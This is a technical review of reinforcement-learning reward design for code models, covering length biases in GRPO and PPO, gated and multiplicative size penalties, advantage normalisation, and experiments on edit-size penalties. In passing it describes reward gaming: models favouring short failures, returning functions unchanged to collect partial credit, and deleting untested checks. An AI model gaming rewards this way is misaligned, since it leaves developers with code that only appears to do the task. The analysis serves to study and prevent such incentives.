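Interest in length grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose responses became steadily longer during reinforcement learning. Many researchers took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that some of the growth might come from the way GRPO averages its loss. Leaving out the limit on the size of each update, GRPO maximises

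$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{\ell_i}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell_i}\rho_{i,t}$$

where G is the number of rollouts in the group, ℓ_i is the number of tokens in rollout i, and A_i is its advantage. The ratio ρ compares a token's probability under the current model with its probability when the rollout was sampled. Because of the division by ℓ_i, each token has a weight of A_i/ℓ_i.

In a group with two right and two wrong responses, each wrong response has an advantage of −1. If one wrong response has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short one and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore penalizes each token of the short response ten times as much, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer over time.

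For correct responses, the bias instead favours brevity, because a response of 100 tokens gets +0.01 per token and one of 1,000 tokens gets +0.001. The bias could help to explain long failed attempts, but over-engineered code works, and the bias should, if anything, discourage long programs that pass.

Liu and colleagues proposed a version called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which removes the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions with both versions. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose, but under ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off. Dr. GRPO restrained that growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. The loss therefore caused only part of the original growth.

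According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), these biases come from GRPO's averaging and normalisation, not from test-based rewards themselves. A developer can therefore remove the biases without changing the reward, although the Dr. GRPO correction makes the gradient estimates noisier.

Later work disagrees about how much the bias matters. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong responses were longer than right ones when a small Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO's averaging. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider the bias "not very significant" in GRPO, because right and wrong responses roughly balance in each update. They found a stronger effect in a related algorithm, GSPO, which computes one probability ratio for a whole response. With the same model and data,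 responses grew under GRPO but shrank under GSPO. Responses also grew under GSPO when they added harder mathematics problems to the training set.

Many training programs now average over all the tokens in a group instead of dividing by response length. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method is also biased. If the wrong responses in a group are on average three times as long as the right ones, they carry three times the weight in the update. Neither rule was better for all the models trained in the paper.

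The length bias that Liu and colleagues identified probably did not cause the large edits in the repair experiments. Ke and colleagues list token averaging among their training settings, so the division by response length that causes this bias did not apply. Their models also wrote out the full program each time, so a one-line fix to a long function could take more tokens than a complete rewrite.

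### Do wrong answers drive length up?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, also trace longer responses to wrong answers, but with a different argument. They object that Liu and colleagues consider only the divisor in the loss, when the sum it divides also gains terms as a response gets longer. They begin their analysis with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO builds on. PPO uses a second network to predict the reward and gives each token its own advantage.

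In PPO, the reward arrives at the last token, and its influence on earlier tokens fades by a factor λ per step. The influence on all the tokens together therefore has a ceiling. If R is the difference between the actual reward and the predicted one, and T is the response's length, the average advantage per token is roughly

$$\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

apart from errors in the predictions. With the common setting λ = 0.95 and an R of −0.5, the total is −10. Spread over 100 tokens, that is −0.1 each, and over 1,000 tokens it is −0.01. A model that keeps failing can thus reduce its loss by writing more. When R is positive, the same arithmetic favours short responses.

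To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Its responses grew longer as the loss fell. They then trained the model on eight problems from a standard mathematics collection, without any length penalty. Its average response across four benchmarks shrank from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, and average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. Accuracy improved only on a set of multiple-choice science questions, and it fell by one to three percentage points on the three mathematics benchmarks.

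Fatemi and colleagues suggest that GRPO can lengthen responses through its effect on the token that ends them. When a response has a negative advantage, training makes all of its tokens less likely, including the end token, so the model becomes more likely to continue. Experiments on a number puzzle in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) support this. Separate runs used only the positive or only the negative advantages, and only the negative ones caused the early growth in response length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a simpler training method, which produced longer outputs when it used wrong responses as well as right ones.

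This pressure exists in GRPO only when a group contains both right and wrong responses. If every response is wrong, all the advantages are zero. When Fatemi and colleagues trained with GRPO on their four unsolved problems, the model's outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suspect this happened because of the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, which tends to be smaller for short responses.

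In later experiments, responses kept growing even on problems the model had mastered, although the argument suggests that they should stop. In *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tracked its responses to fixed sets of questions that it already solved reliably. After 400 steps, these responses were 40 to 45% longer than the shortest average length the model had reached at the required accuracy. When the model was trained only on hard problems, they were 50 to 58% longer. The longer responses contained more hesitation words and more repeated phrases.

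Wan and colleagues attribute the longer answers on easy questions to training on hard ones. When every response in a group is correct, the group produces no learning signal, so training does nothing to keep answers to easy questions short. Updates from hard questions still change the parameters that the model uses for every question. This is probably not the only cause, since *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports the same growth on easy questions after supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers and receives no penalty for wrong ones.

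Something similar could happen with code. A model might learn on hard tasks that broad validation or a fresh rewrite helps, then do the same on easy tasks. Because every attempt at an easy task passes, training would not correct this. This would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that models made some of their largest unnecessary edits on bugs they could easily fix. But nobody has traced those edits back to training on harder tasks.

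### Reward models and judges that prefer length

Before test-based rewards became common, developers trained chat models largely on scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Singhal and colleagues found that much of the improvement in these scores came from longer responses. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) cites this as one plausible reason models write verbose code.

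The problem persists in newer reward models. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter language model to score answers to open-ended requests. During training the answers grew longer while the reasoning before them did not, so the team added a penalty for answers that outgrew the reasoning. The requests covered writing, conversation and general questions, not programming in particular.

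A reward based only on tests does not use such a judge, so this bias cannot explain the growth in edits that Ke and colleagues observed. The bias may still affect commercial coding models, whose developers often combine several kinds of training. Over-engineering in a finished model is therefore weak evidence about the effects of test-based training alone.

The bias could return if developers use a language model to grade the readability of code. Kadam warns that a preference for length distorts such judges' scores, but does not report how strongly it affects their scores for code. Developers who replace a length penalty with a judge's score should check whether the judge scores programs higher just for being longer.

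### From longer responses to longer code

Reinforcement learning on code does not always lengthen responses. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports training models with GRPO on 374 simple Python problems. The reward was the share of unit tests passed, with a deduction for responses without a code block. The median response became shorter for both Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, even though the training averaged the loss within each response, as in the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues criticise.

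Plesner and colleagues noticed that early responses often contained long, repetitive reasoning and ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Shorter reasoning would have helped the models finish, which may be why the responses shrank. This suggests that whether responses grow or shrink depends partly on how a model fails at the start. If it fails because its reasoning is too long, a reward for passing tests can favour shorter responses.

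Their measure covers the whole response, so it shows little about the length of the programs. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning followed by a 200-token program. Doubling the program lengthens the response by only about 4%, and cutting 200 tokens of reasoning would cancel the increase. Responses can therefore get shorter while the programs in them get longer.

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, published up to October 2026, and knew of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. Kadam also knew of no direct study of how GRPO's length bias or preference reward models affect code quality. The closest evidence is the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, in which Qwen 3.6 Plus made larger edits but added less complexity when it reasoned more. That comparison covered one model at two settings and did not measure the effect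 of training.

The missing measurement should not be difficult to make. Researchers would need to train a model on correctness alone and, throughout training, count the tokens in its reasoning separately from those in its finished programs. Comparing only passing programs on a fixed set of tasks would keep changes in success rate or task difficulty from distorting the result.

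## How is the penalty combined with the correctness reward?

Trainers combine the penalty with the correctness reward in four main ways. They subtract it from every rollout, subtract it only from rollouts that pass, subtract it only from passing rollouts on tasks the model mostly solves, or multiply the test score by a factor that shrinks as the code or edit grows. The method affects whether failing code is rewarded for being short, and how much success a model can give up in exchange for shorter code. Under GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation can also cancel the coefficient that trainers use to keep the penalty small.

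### Penalising every rollout or only those that pass

The simplest reward subtracts a penalty from every rollout:

$$r = c - \lambda L$$

In the reward c − λL, c is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, L is the measured size, and λ is the deduction per unit of size. This is parsimony pressure with test results in place of fitness. The penalty also applies to code that fails, so a short failure always scores higher than a long one.

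A gated penalty removes that difference. Zhu and colleagues trained models to repair planted bugs with the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1 - e & \text{if the repair passes} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

where e is the excess edit distance. Every failure scores −0.2, whatever its size.

The table works a group of four rollouts through both rewards, with e as the measure of size in each and λ = 1.

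| Rollout | e | Ungated: reward | Ungated: advantage | Gated: reward | Gated: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix, passes | 0 | 1.0 | +1.09 | 0.1 | +1.63 |
| Larger rewrite, passes | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.78 | −0.1 | 0.00 |
| Small wrong change, fails | 0 | 0.0 | −0.47 | −0.2 | −0.82 |
| Large wrong rewrite, fails | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.41 | −0.2 | −0.82 |

In this group the ungated penalty does little harm. Both working repairs have positive advantages and both failures have negative ones, although the advantage is less negative for the small wrong change than for the large one.

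The ungated reward becomes a problem when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose four failed repairs have excesses of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their ungated rewards are 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The failure that changed the least gets a larger advantage than the working fix did in the mixed group. On a task the model cannot yet solve, training therefore teaches it to change as little as possible. With the gated reward, all four failures score −0.2, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

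Lowering λ doesn't help. At λ = 0.001 the rewards are a thousand times closer together, but the standard deviation is also a thousand times smaller, so the advantages are the same. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves this for any small extra term that supplies most of the differences among failed rollouts, and tests it on agents in simulated household tasks. The extra term in those tests was a bonus for predicting the agent's next observation rather than a length penalty, but the arithmetic is identical. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about the same size, and all three runs ended with the agent succeeding at most 1% of the time.

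Some rewards gate the penalty only in part. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, list the one designed for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A correct response of length ℓ receives

$$0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

on top of its correctness reward, where the minimum and maximum are those of the group. A wrong response receives the same amount, capped at zero. A short failure thus earns no bonus, but a failure longer than the midpoint still loses reward, so an all-fail group continues to favour brevity. When Li and colleagues trained with this reward on mathematics, training collapsed, which they attribute to the missing gate.

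The closest test of gating in code concerns speed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write correct, fast programs. When wrong programs could also earn the speed bonus, 36 to 42% of the model's first attempts were correct. When only correct programs could earn it, 46 to 48% were, about the same as when the model was trained only for correctness with the same tests (46.9%). Fast wrong programs are easy to write, and so are short wrong ones, so the result probably carries over to size. The researchers didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, which suggests that ungated rewards can do harm even without that step.

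A gate does not guarantee that working code outranks broken code. Zhu and colleagues point out that, under their reward, a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores worse than a failure. If the working rewrite in the table had an excess of 0.4, its reward would be −0.3 and its advantage would be −1.00, compared with an advantage of −0.33 for each failure. Training would discourage the working repair three times as strongly as the broken ones. Excesses of this size are common, since GPT-5.5's passing repairs averaged 0.30.

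Adding 0.2 to every reward and dividing by 0.3 makes the steepness of this penalty easier to see and leaves standardised advantages unchanged. Failures then score 0 and passing repairs score about 1 − 3.3e. Every pass outranks every failure only if the largest possible rescaled penalty is below 1.

### How much success is shorter code worth?

Suppose that failures score 0 and passing code scores 1 − s, where s is the average penalty. A model that passes with probability p earns p(1 − s) on average. If it moves to a terser style with pass rate p′ and average penalty s′, its reward rises when

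$$p'(1 - s') > p(1 - s)$$

With a gated penalty, a model can still get a higher average reward while solving fewer tasks. For example, cutting the penalty from 0.20 to 0.05 raises the average reward as long as the pass rate stays above 84% of its old level, since 0.80/0.95 is about 0.84.

Under this condition, if the penalty is capped at 0.05, shorter code can never make up for losing more than 5% of the successes. This holds for both hard and easy tasks because the whole reward for a task shrinks with its pass rate.

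Ungated subtraction offers no such protection. The average reward is p − λL, so shorter code gets a higher average reward whenever the reduction in penalty, λ(L − L′), is larger than the drop in pass rate, p − p′. If a model solves a task 4% of the time and can reduce its penalty by 0.05 by writing less, its average reward rises even if the shorter code never passes.

For the reward of Zhu and colleagues, the average is

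$$p(0.1 - e) + (1 - p)(-0.2) = p(0.3 - e) - 0.2$$

where e is now the average excess of the repairs that pass. They report an average of 0.189 for a model they trained on correctness alone and 0.050 for one trained with the full reward. Moving from the first value to the second raises the average reward as long as

$$\frac{p'}{p} > \frac{0.3 - 0.189}{0.3 - 0.050} = 0.444$$

The published formula implies that the smaller edits would have earned a higher average reward as long as the pass rate stayed above about 33%, or about 44% of the correctness-only model's 73.5%. In the experiment the pass rate rose slightly, probably because the smallest edit to a planted bug is usually also the correct one. The same reward could do more damage on tasks where a complete fix takes more code than a partial one.

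These break-even points assume that training maximises the average reward. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which gives some groups more weight than others, so the real thresholds will differ somewhat.

### Penalising size only on tasks the model mostly solves

Ke and colleagues add a second gate to their penalty for large edits. Their method, Edit-Aware GRPO (EA-GRPO), first computes the share of a group's rollouts that pass. If that share is below a threshold α, every pass scores 1 and every failure scores 0. If it reaches α, a passing rollout scores

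$$r_i = 1 - \beta \cdot \sigma\left(\frac{D_i - \text{mean}(D)}{\text{std}(D)}\right)$$

and failures still score 0. D_i is the rollout's edit cost, measured in lines as before, and the mean and standard deviation cover only the passing rollouts. The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 for an edit of average size, 0.73 for one that is a standard deviation above average, and 0.27 for one that is a standard deviation below.

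The sigmoid keeps the penalty below β. At β = 0.05, the value used for the paper's main results, every passing repair scores between 0.95 and 1, so a working repair always scores higher than a broken one, however large the edit. By the break-even condition, the model also cannot raise its average reward if it loses more than 5% of its successes.

The threshold exempts tasks on which successes are rare from the size penalty. Ke and colleagues sample eight repairs per program and set α at 0.8 for their main results, so the penalty applies only when at least seven pass. With fewer passes, any repair that works can earn full credit. A drawback is that large edits on hard tasks go unpenalised, and the model may start making them on easier tasks too, as seems to happen with reasoning length in mathematics.

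A trainer can also phase the penalty in gradually. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, give correct mathematical answers a bonus for conciseness. The bonus's weight rises smoothly with the share of correct answers in the group, which avoids a sudden change between six and seven passes out of eight. A separate model, trained on about 66,000 scored solutions, judges conciseness instead of a length count, but it may have a length bias of its own.

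Standardising the edit cost preserves the ranking of edits within a group but loses most of the information about how much they differ. If exactly two repairs pass, one always lies a standard deviation above their mean and the other a standard deviation below. Edits covering 10% and 11% of the program therefore receive the same two penalties as edits covering 10% and 90%.

### Multiplying the test score by a size factor

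Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained a model to edit functions in Rust, a programming language, that another model had written. Each task asks for a change that a developer had made in a real project. The reward is a product:

$$r = R_{\text{exec}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \frac{D_m}{D_h}}$$

R_exec is a score between 0 and 1 for building the code and passing its tests. D_m and D_h measure the size of the model's edit and the developer's edit, each calculated as (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). α sets the steepness of the penalty and is unrelated to the accuracy threshold in EA-GRPO.

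With α = 0.33, which Zhong and colleagues use, an edit the same size as the developer's keeps 75% of its test score. The penalty grows quickly for larger edits because it multiplies characters by lines. Suppose the developer changed 60 characters on two lines, so D_h is 61 × 3, or 183. A model that changes 120 characters on four lines has a D_m of 605 and keeps 48% of its score. If it changes 600 characters on 20 lines, D_m is 12,621 and it keeps only 4%.

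If the tests give only a pass or a fail, multiplying the test score by a length factor is equivalent to a gated penalty. Li and colleagues show this by considering the two cases. A failure scores 0 whatever the factor is, and a pass scores the factor itself, which is 1 minus some penalty. The two designs differ only when the test score can take values in between. The effect of length is then proportional to the score, so it is half as large for a rollout with half the credit.

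CROCODIL gives partial credit. A successful build contributes 0.2, the share of previously passing tests that still pass contributes up to 0.4, and the share of newly passing tests contributes up to 0.4. This creates an incentive to do nothing. An untouched function that still builds scores 0.2 for the build and 0.4 for the old tests, and the size factor barely reduces this total of 0.6. A complete and correct edit scores less than 0.6 once D_m exceeds about twice D_h, which happens when the edit is about 40% larger than the developer's in both characters and lines.

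This calculation applies only where the old function still compiles with the rest of the developer's change; otherwise, returning it unchanged earns no credit. Zhong and colleagues did see their trained model return some functions unchanged, which they attribute to the size term. Partial credit makes sense for hard tasks, where complete solutions are rare, but combined with a steep size factor it can make leaving the function unchanged the better choice. A trainer could avoid this by giving credit for old tests only when at least one new test passes.

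### How a small penalty becomes the whole signal

The coefficient of a gated penalty works as intended only in groups that contain failures. Suppose that every rollout in a group passes and receives the reward 1 − βs_i, where s_i is its size score. The group's mean reward is 1 − βs̄, with s̄ the average size score, and its standard deviation is β times the standard deviation of the size scores. The advantage is then

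$$A_i = \frac{(1 - \beta s_i) - (1 - \beta \bar{s})}{\beta \cdot \text{std}(s)} = -\frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\text{std}(s)}$$

and β has disappeared. A penalty of 0.5 per unit and one of 0.0005 produce the same update. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but at a typical value of one millionth it matters only for extremely small penalties.

The advantages also may not reflect how much longer a program is. If three of four passing rollouts are equally long and the fourth is longer, the advantages are +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth, whether the fourth program has one extra token or a thousand extra lines. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to act safely, derives a matching result for penalties on unsafe behaviour. Once the penalty accounts for nearly all the variation in a group of G rollouts, a single unsafe rollout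 receives an advantage of −√(G − 1), or about −3.9 for 16 rollouts, and raising the penalty further does not change it.

When some rollouts fail, β matters again, because the gap between 0 and 1 then accounts for most of the standard deviation. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of rollouts that pass. Even when seven out of eight pass, it is 0.33, which is large next to a penalty of a few hundredths.

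In EA-GRPO, the pressure to keep edits small can change abruptly between seven passes and eight. Suppose all eight repairs in a group pass, four with small edits and four with large edits of equal size. Ke and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, so the small edits get an advantage of +1 and the large ones −1, a difference of 2. If one of the large repairs fails, the group still meets the threshold of 0.8, but at β = 0.05 the difference between small and large passing repairs drops to about 0.07, a nearly thirtyfold reduction.

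Groups without failures become common as a model improves. If attempts are independent, a model that passes a task 90% of the time passes all eight of its attempts about 43% of the time. At a 98% pass rate, this rises to about 85%. Late in training, much of the learning signal can therefore come from groups in which rewards differ only because of size.

When every rollout passes, the correctness reward provides no training signal. Preferring the shortest program isn't necessarily a fault in that case, since a regulariser is meant to do this. The process is also partly self-correcting, because if the model shortens its code until an attempt fails, that attempt gets a strongly negative advantage.

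However, the correction depends on the tests. A model can delete a useful check that no test exercises without failing any test. On well-solved tasks, a seemingly cautious penalty coefficient therefore does little to protect untested behaviour.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives tiny differences in length too much influence. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reports that the division makes updates noisier when the rewards in a group are close together. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that it helps when reward differences are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. Token counts are exact, but a difference of three tokens is poor evidence that one program is more over-engineered than another. When every program in a group passes, that difference can count as much as one of 300 tokens.

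### Three remedies for the cancellation

Trainers can leave out groups in which every rollout passes. Li and colleagues do this because, unless all the responses in such a group are equally long, some correct ones must receive negative advantages, however weak the penalty. They extend the argument to groups in which nearly every response is correct, but there the strength of the penalty matters. With 15 correct responses out of 16, the longest correct one keeps a positive advantage as long as its reward is less than about 6% below the average for correct responses.

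Leaving out these groups means the model gets no training in brevity on the tasks it solves most reliably, where unnecessary code is easiest to identify and success is least likely to be lost. It also wastes the time spent generating and testing those rollouts. Skipping groups in which every rollout fails may not fully fix an ungated reward. When Wang tried this with the prediction bonus, the success rate recovered only partly and stayed about ten percentage points below that of training without the bonus.

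Another remedy is to subtract the group's mean but not divide by its standard deviation, as in the Dr. GRPO variant of Liu and colleagues. In an all-pass group the advantage is then

$$A_i = -\beta (s_i - \bar{s})$$

and stays proportional to β. Take four passing rollouts, one of which has a size score 0.4 above the others. With β = 0.05, its advantage is −0.015, where the standardised version gives −1.73. A small penalty again has a small effect next to the difference between a pass and a failure. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that another common method, which compares each rollout with the average of the others, gives the same advantages up to a constant factor.

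The evidence for removing the division is encouraging but indirect, because it comes from secondary rewards other than size. When Wang removed only the division and kept the prediction bonus, the agents recovered from near-total failure to the success rate of ordinary training. Chambon and colleagues also leave out the division, so that a chance difference in running time cannot dominate a group. Removing it reduces the weight of tasks that the model nearly always or almost never solves, which may slow learning on the hardest ones. The gate is still needed, because without it short failures would score higher than long ones in a group where every attempt fails.

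A third solution is a tolerance, which leaves responses below a certain length unpenalized. DAPO, an open training system whose length penalty Li and colleagues list, deducts nothing until a response approaches a fixed limit, then deducts steadily more up to a maximum at the limit. If all the rollouts in a group are correct and short enough to avoid the deduction, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero, so the penalty no longer pushes the model to write less. Dividing every length by a fixed number, without a tolerance, would not have this effect because the number cancels in the same way as β.

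Chambon and colleagues use a stricter version for speed. Their most successful reward is pass or fail, and a program passes only if it is correct and fast enough compared with human-written programs. The equivalent for edits would be to accept a repair only if it works and changes no more than, say, twice as much as the reference does. This removes the coefficient, but it treats a correct repair that is slightly too large as a failure. If the limit is so tight that no repair in a group meets it, the group provides no training signal. Early in training with such speed rewards, 40 to 50% of groups had the same reward for every attempt.

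### Which size counts as normal?

Twenty extra lines are far too many for a one-line repair but may be trivial in a new feature. All the designs except plain subtraction therefore compare the size of each rollout with a reference size, and they require different data to compute it.

| Reference size | Example | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every task | Ungated subtraction, DAPO's length limit | None beyond the count | Tasks that need more code pay more |
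| The known smallest repair | Zhu and colleagues | A trusted minimal fix for each bug | Such fixes rarely exist outside artificial bugs |
| The developer's edit | Zhong and colleagues | A finished human change for each task | The developer's edit may not be the smallest one |
| The group's own rollouts | Ke and colleagues, Li and colleagues | None beyond the rollouts | The target moves as the model changes |

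A fixed reference is the easiest to set up and suits similar tasks. If the tasks vary widely, it penalizes those that need the most code most heavily, which may lead a model to leave out parts of the solution.

References for each task solve this problem, but they are only as good as the solutions they come from. Zhu and colleagues use a reference that only undoes the planted bug, and even that is not always the smallest repair. Across the training methods they compared, 8.5% of the passing repairs to unfamiliar kinds of bug changed fewer tokens than the reference did. Such repairs have a negative excess and earn more than 0.1.

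Developers' edits are more widely available, since public projects contain many finished changes. In CROCODIL, however, the developer changed a human-written function, while the model has to make the same change to another model's version of it. If that version is organised differently, the right edit may be much larger or smaller than D_h.

The penalties also differ in whether they subtract a reference or divide by it. Excess edit distance subtracts the reference and is a fraction of program length, so 20 unnecessary tokens raise it by about 0.2 in a 100-token function and 0.05 in a 400-token one. CROCODIL divides by the size of the developer's edit, so 20 unnecessary characters raise the penalty far more if the developer changed five characters than if the developer changed 500. Subtraction suits small repairs, where any excess stands out. Division suits a mixture of small and large tasks,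 although it is harsh when the developer's edit is tiny.

Group-relative references need no outside solution. Li and colleagues call their method Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3) and compute

$$r_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \frac{\ell_i}{\bar{\ell}}}$$

where R_i is the task reward, ℓ_i is the length of the response and ℓ̄ is the average length in the group. With α = 0.33, correct responses of half, equal to and one and a half times the average length score 0.86, 0.75 and 0.67. The length here is that of the whole response, including the reasoning, so GR3 in its published form is not a penalty on code. Zhong and colleagues took over the shape of the formula and its α, but replaced response length with edit size and the group average with the developer's edit.

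Li and colleagues divide by the mean length because dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences on easy tasks, where a model's responses tend to be similar in length. If the average response has 1,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 5, a sigmoid of the standardised length, like the one in EA-GRPO, gives a correct response of 1,010 tokens a penalty of 0.88, against 0.50 for a response of average length. Under GR3, the ten extra tokens lower the reward by only 0.002. When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics with a standardised penalty, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 76.0% or less on an easier test but held steady on a harder one.

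EA-GRPO standardises edit costs in the same way, and its threshold limits the penalty to tasks that are easy for the model. The risk is probably smaller for repairs than for reasoning, because a repair that passes the tests has to contain at least the necessary change, whereas a model can always cut another reasoning step and guess the answer.

Dividing by the mean, as GR3 does, makes less difference in all-pass groups because GRPO standardises the rewards afterwards. For small α, the advantage of a correct response in these groups is again the number of standard deviations between its length and the average. Dividing by the mean therefore protects easy tasks only if the trainer also filters out all-pass groups, as Li and colleagues do, or stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

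Measuring length against the group average also sets no minimum length below which the penalty stops. If every response becomes half as long, the average halves too, so the ratios stay the same and the longer responses in each group still lose reward. For bug repairs, the necessary change limits how short the response can get. New programs have no old code to preserve and often no trusted minimum length, and two correct solutions may use algorithms that need different amounts of code. The penalty then favours the shorter program, even if the longer one is easier to read or extend.

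## Does penalising the size of code or edits make models write simpler code?

Penalising the size of edits makes models write smaller repairs, usually without lowering the share that work. Three training experiments on single functions support this, and the one that also measured complexity found simpler code. There is less evidence for whole programs. For new features, where over-engineering probably matters most, the closest evidence comes from giving agents feedback while they work rather than training them.

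### Smaller edits, about as many successes

Ke and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison. They trained the same models twice on the same data, once rewarding correctness alone and once adding their penalty on large edits. As before, a small repair is one that passes with an edit no larger than the reference repair.

| Model and language | Attempts that pass, correctness only → with penalty | Small repairs, untrained | Small repairs, correctness only | Small repairs, with penalty |
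|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 80.52% → 79.05% | 33.72% | 34.27% | 67.96% |
| 7B, Python | 89.82% → 91.19% | 60.67% | 47.44% | 81.62% |
| 3B, Verilog | 47.90% → 52.64% | 34.08% | 18.55% | 37.40% |
| 7B, Verilog | 68.37% → 68.66% | 36.70% | 8.49% | 68.11% |

Part of the gain only reverses the harm from training on correctness alone. This accounts for most of the gain for the 3B model in Verilog, where small repairs ended barely above the untrained level and fell from 74% to 71% of passing attempts. The 7B model improved well beyond its starting point in both languages.

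In Verilog, 99% of the 7B model's passing repairs were small. This figure may overstate how well the method works, because the test bugs came from the same collection of programs as the training bugs, and a model had inserted both. The Python test is more demanding because the training tasks came from the programming site LeetCode, while people inserted the test bugs into the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues had used to test Codex.

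The penalty may have made the 3B model's attempts in Python less varied. Given ten attempts, the untrained model repaired 86% of the functions at least once, the correctness-only model 88%, and the penalised model 81%. The penalised model repaired almost as many, 79%, with one attempt, so its ten attempts must have been very similar. The penalty had almost no such effect on the 7B model.

Small edits also make repairs faster to generate. Some systems use the old code as a guess at what the model will write next, and the model checks many tokens of that guess at once. This works well as long as the code stays the same. Compared with the untrained models, the penalised models wrote up to 15% faster with this method, and the models trained only for correctness wrote up to 35% slower.

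Zhu and colleagues found a similar benefit with a different penalty and different data. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 4,141 Python programs with one to ten planted bugs each, and tested it on 400 programs with 20 kinds of bug absent from the training data, such as swapping "min" and "max". Compared with training on correctness alone, adding the penalty raised the pass rate from 73.5% to 78.2% and reduced the excess edit distance from 0.189 to 0.050. Added cognitive complexity fell from 0.68 to 0.19 points, so the smaller repairs were also simpler.

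The higher pass rate may be specific to planted bugs, where the smallest edit is usually right. A variant that rewarded only small edits still passed 77.5% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues used more realistic tasks, each based on a developer's change to a function in a real Rust project. They were interested in teams that use several coding assistants, where one model often edits another's code. Four open models tended to make larger edits to other models' functions than to their own. This held in 14 of 16 pairings, although only seven of the differences were statistically significant.

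They trained Olmo3 7B, which edited most heavily of the five models they compared. The 355 training tasks all used functions written by Qwen3.5, while the test used functions from other projects, written by five models. In the table, a size score of 0 means the smallest edit that any of seven editors made on a task, and 1 means the largest.

| Who wrote the function | Tasks | Edits that pass all tests, before → after | Size score, all tasks | Size score, tasks that both versions pass |
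|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 603 | 16.9% → 19.1% | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.31 → 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 456 | 16.2% → 18.4% | 0.54 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.22 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 225 | 20.0% → 25.3% | 0.51 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 518 | 12.4% → 20.8% | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.34 → 0.25 |
| Olmo3 7B itself | 79 | 24.1% → 20.3% | 0.47 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.02 (ten tasks or fewer) |

Across all tasks, the size score fell by more than half. This overstates the benefit, because unfinished edits are also small, and the trained model returned about a fifth of the functions unchanged. In the last column, which compares only successful edits, the score fell by between about 26% and 42% for functions written by other models. The lower pass rate on Olmo's own functions is a difference of three tasks out of 79, so it could easily be chance.

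Zhong and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one, but not with a version trained on test results alone. The higher pass rates could therefore come from the part of the reward that scores building and testing. The smaller edits are more plausibly due to the penalty, since training on correctness alone made edits larger in Ke and colleagues' experiments.

One of their examples shows the penalty reducing over-engineering as well as over-editing. The task was to add one branch to a function so that it could handle another processor architecture. The trained model added only the branch, while the untrained model also invented a new data type for architectures, got its syntax wrong and broke the build.

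### What the model learns, and how far it carries

Training a model to prefer small edits is useful only if the preference carries over to bugs unlike those in training and the model keeps its other skills. Zhu and colleagues tested this by comparing reinforcement learning with three other ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same programs.

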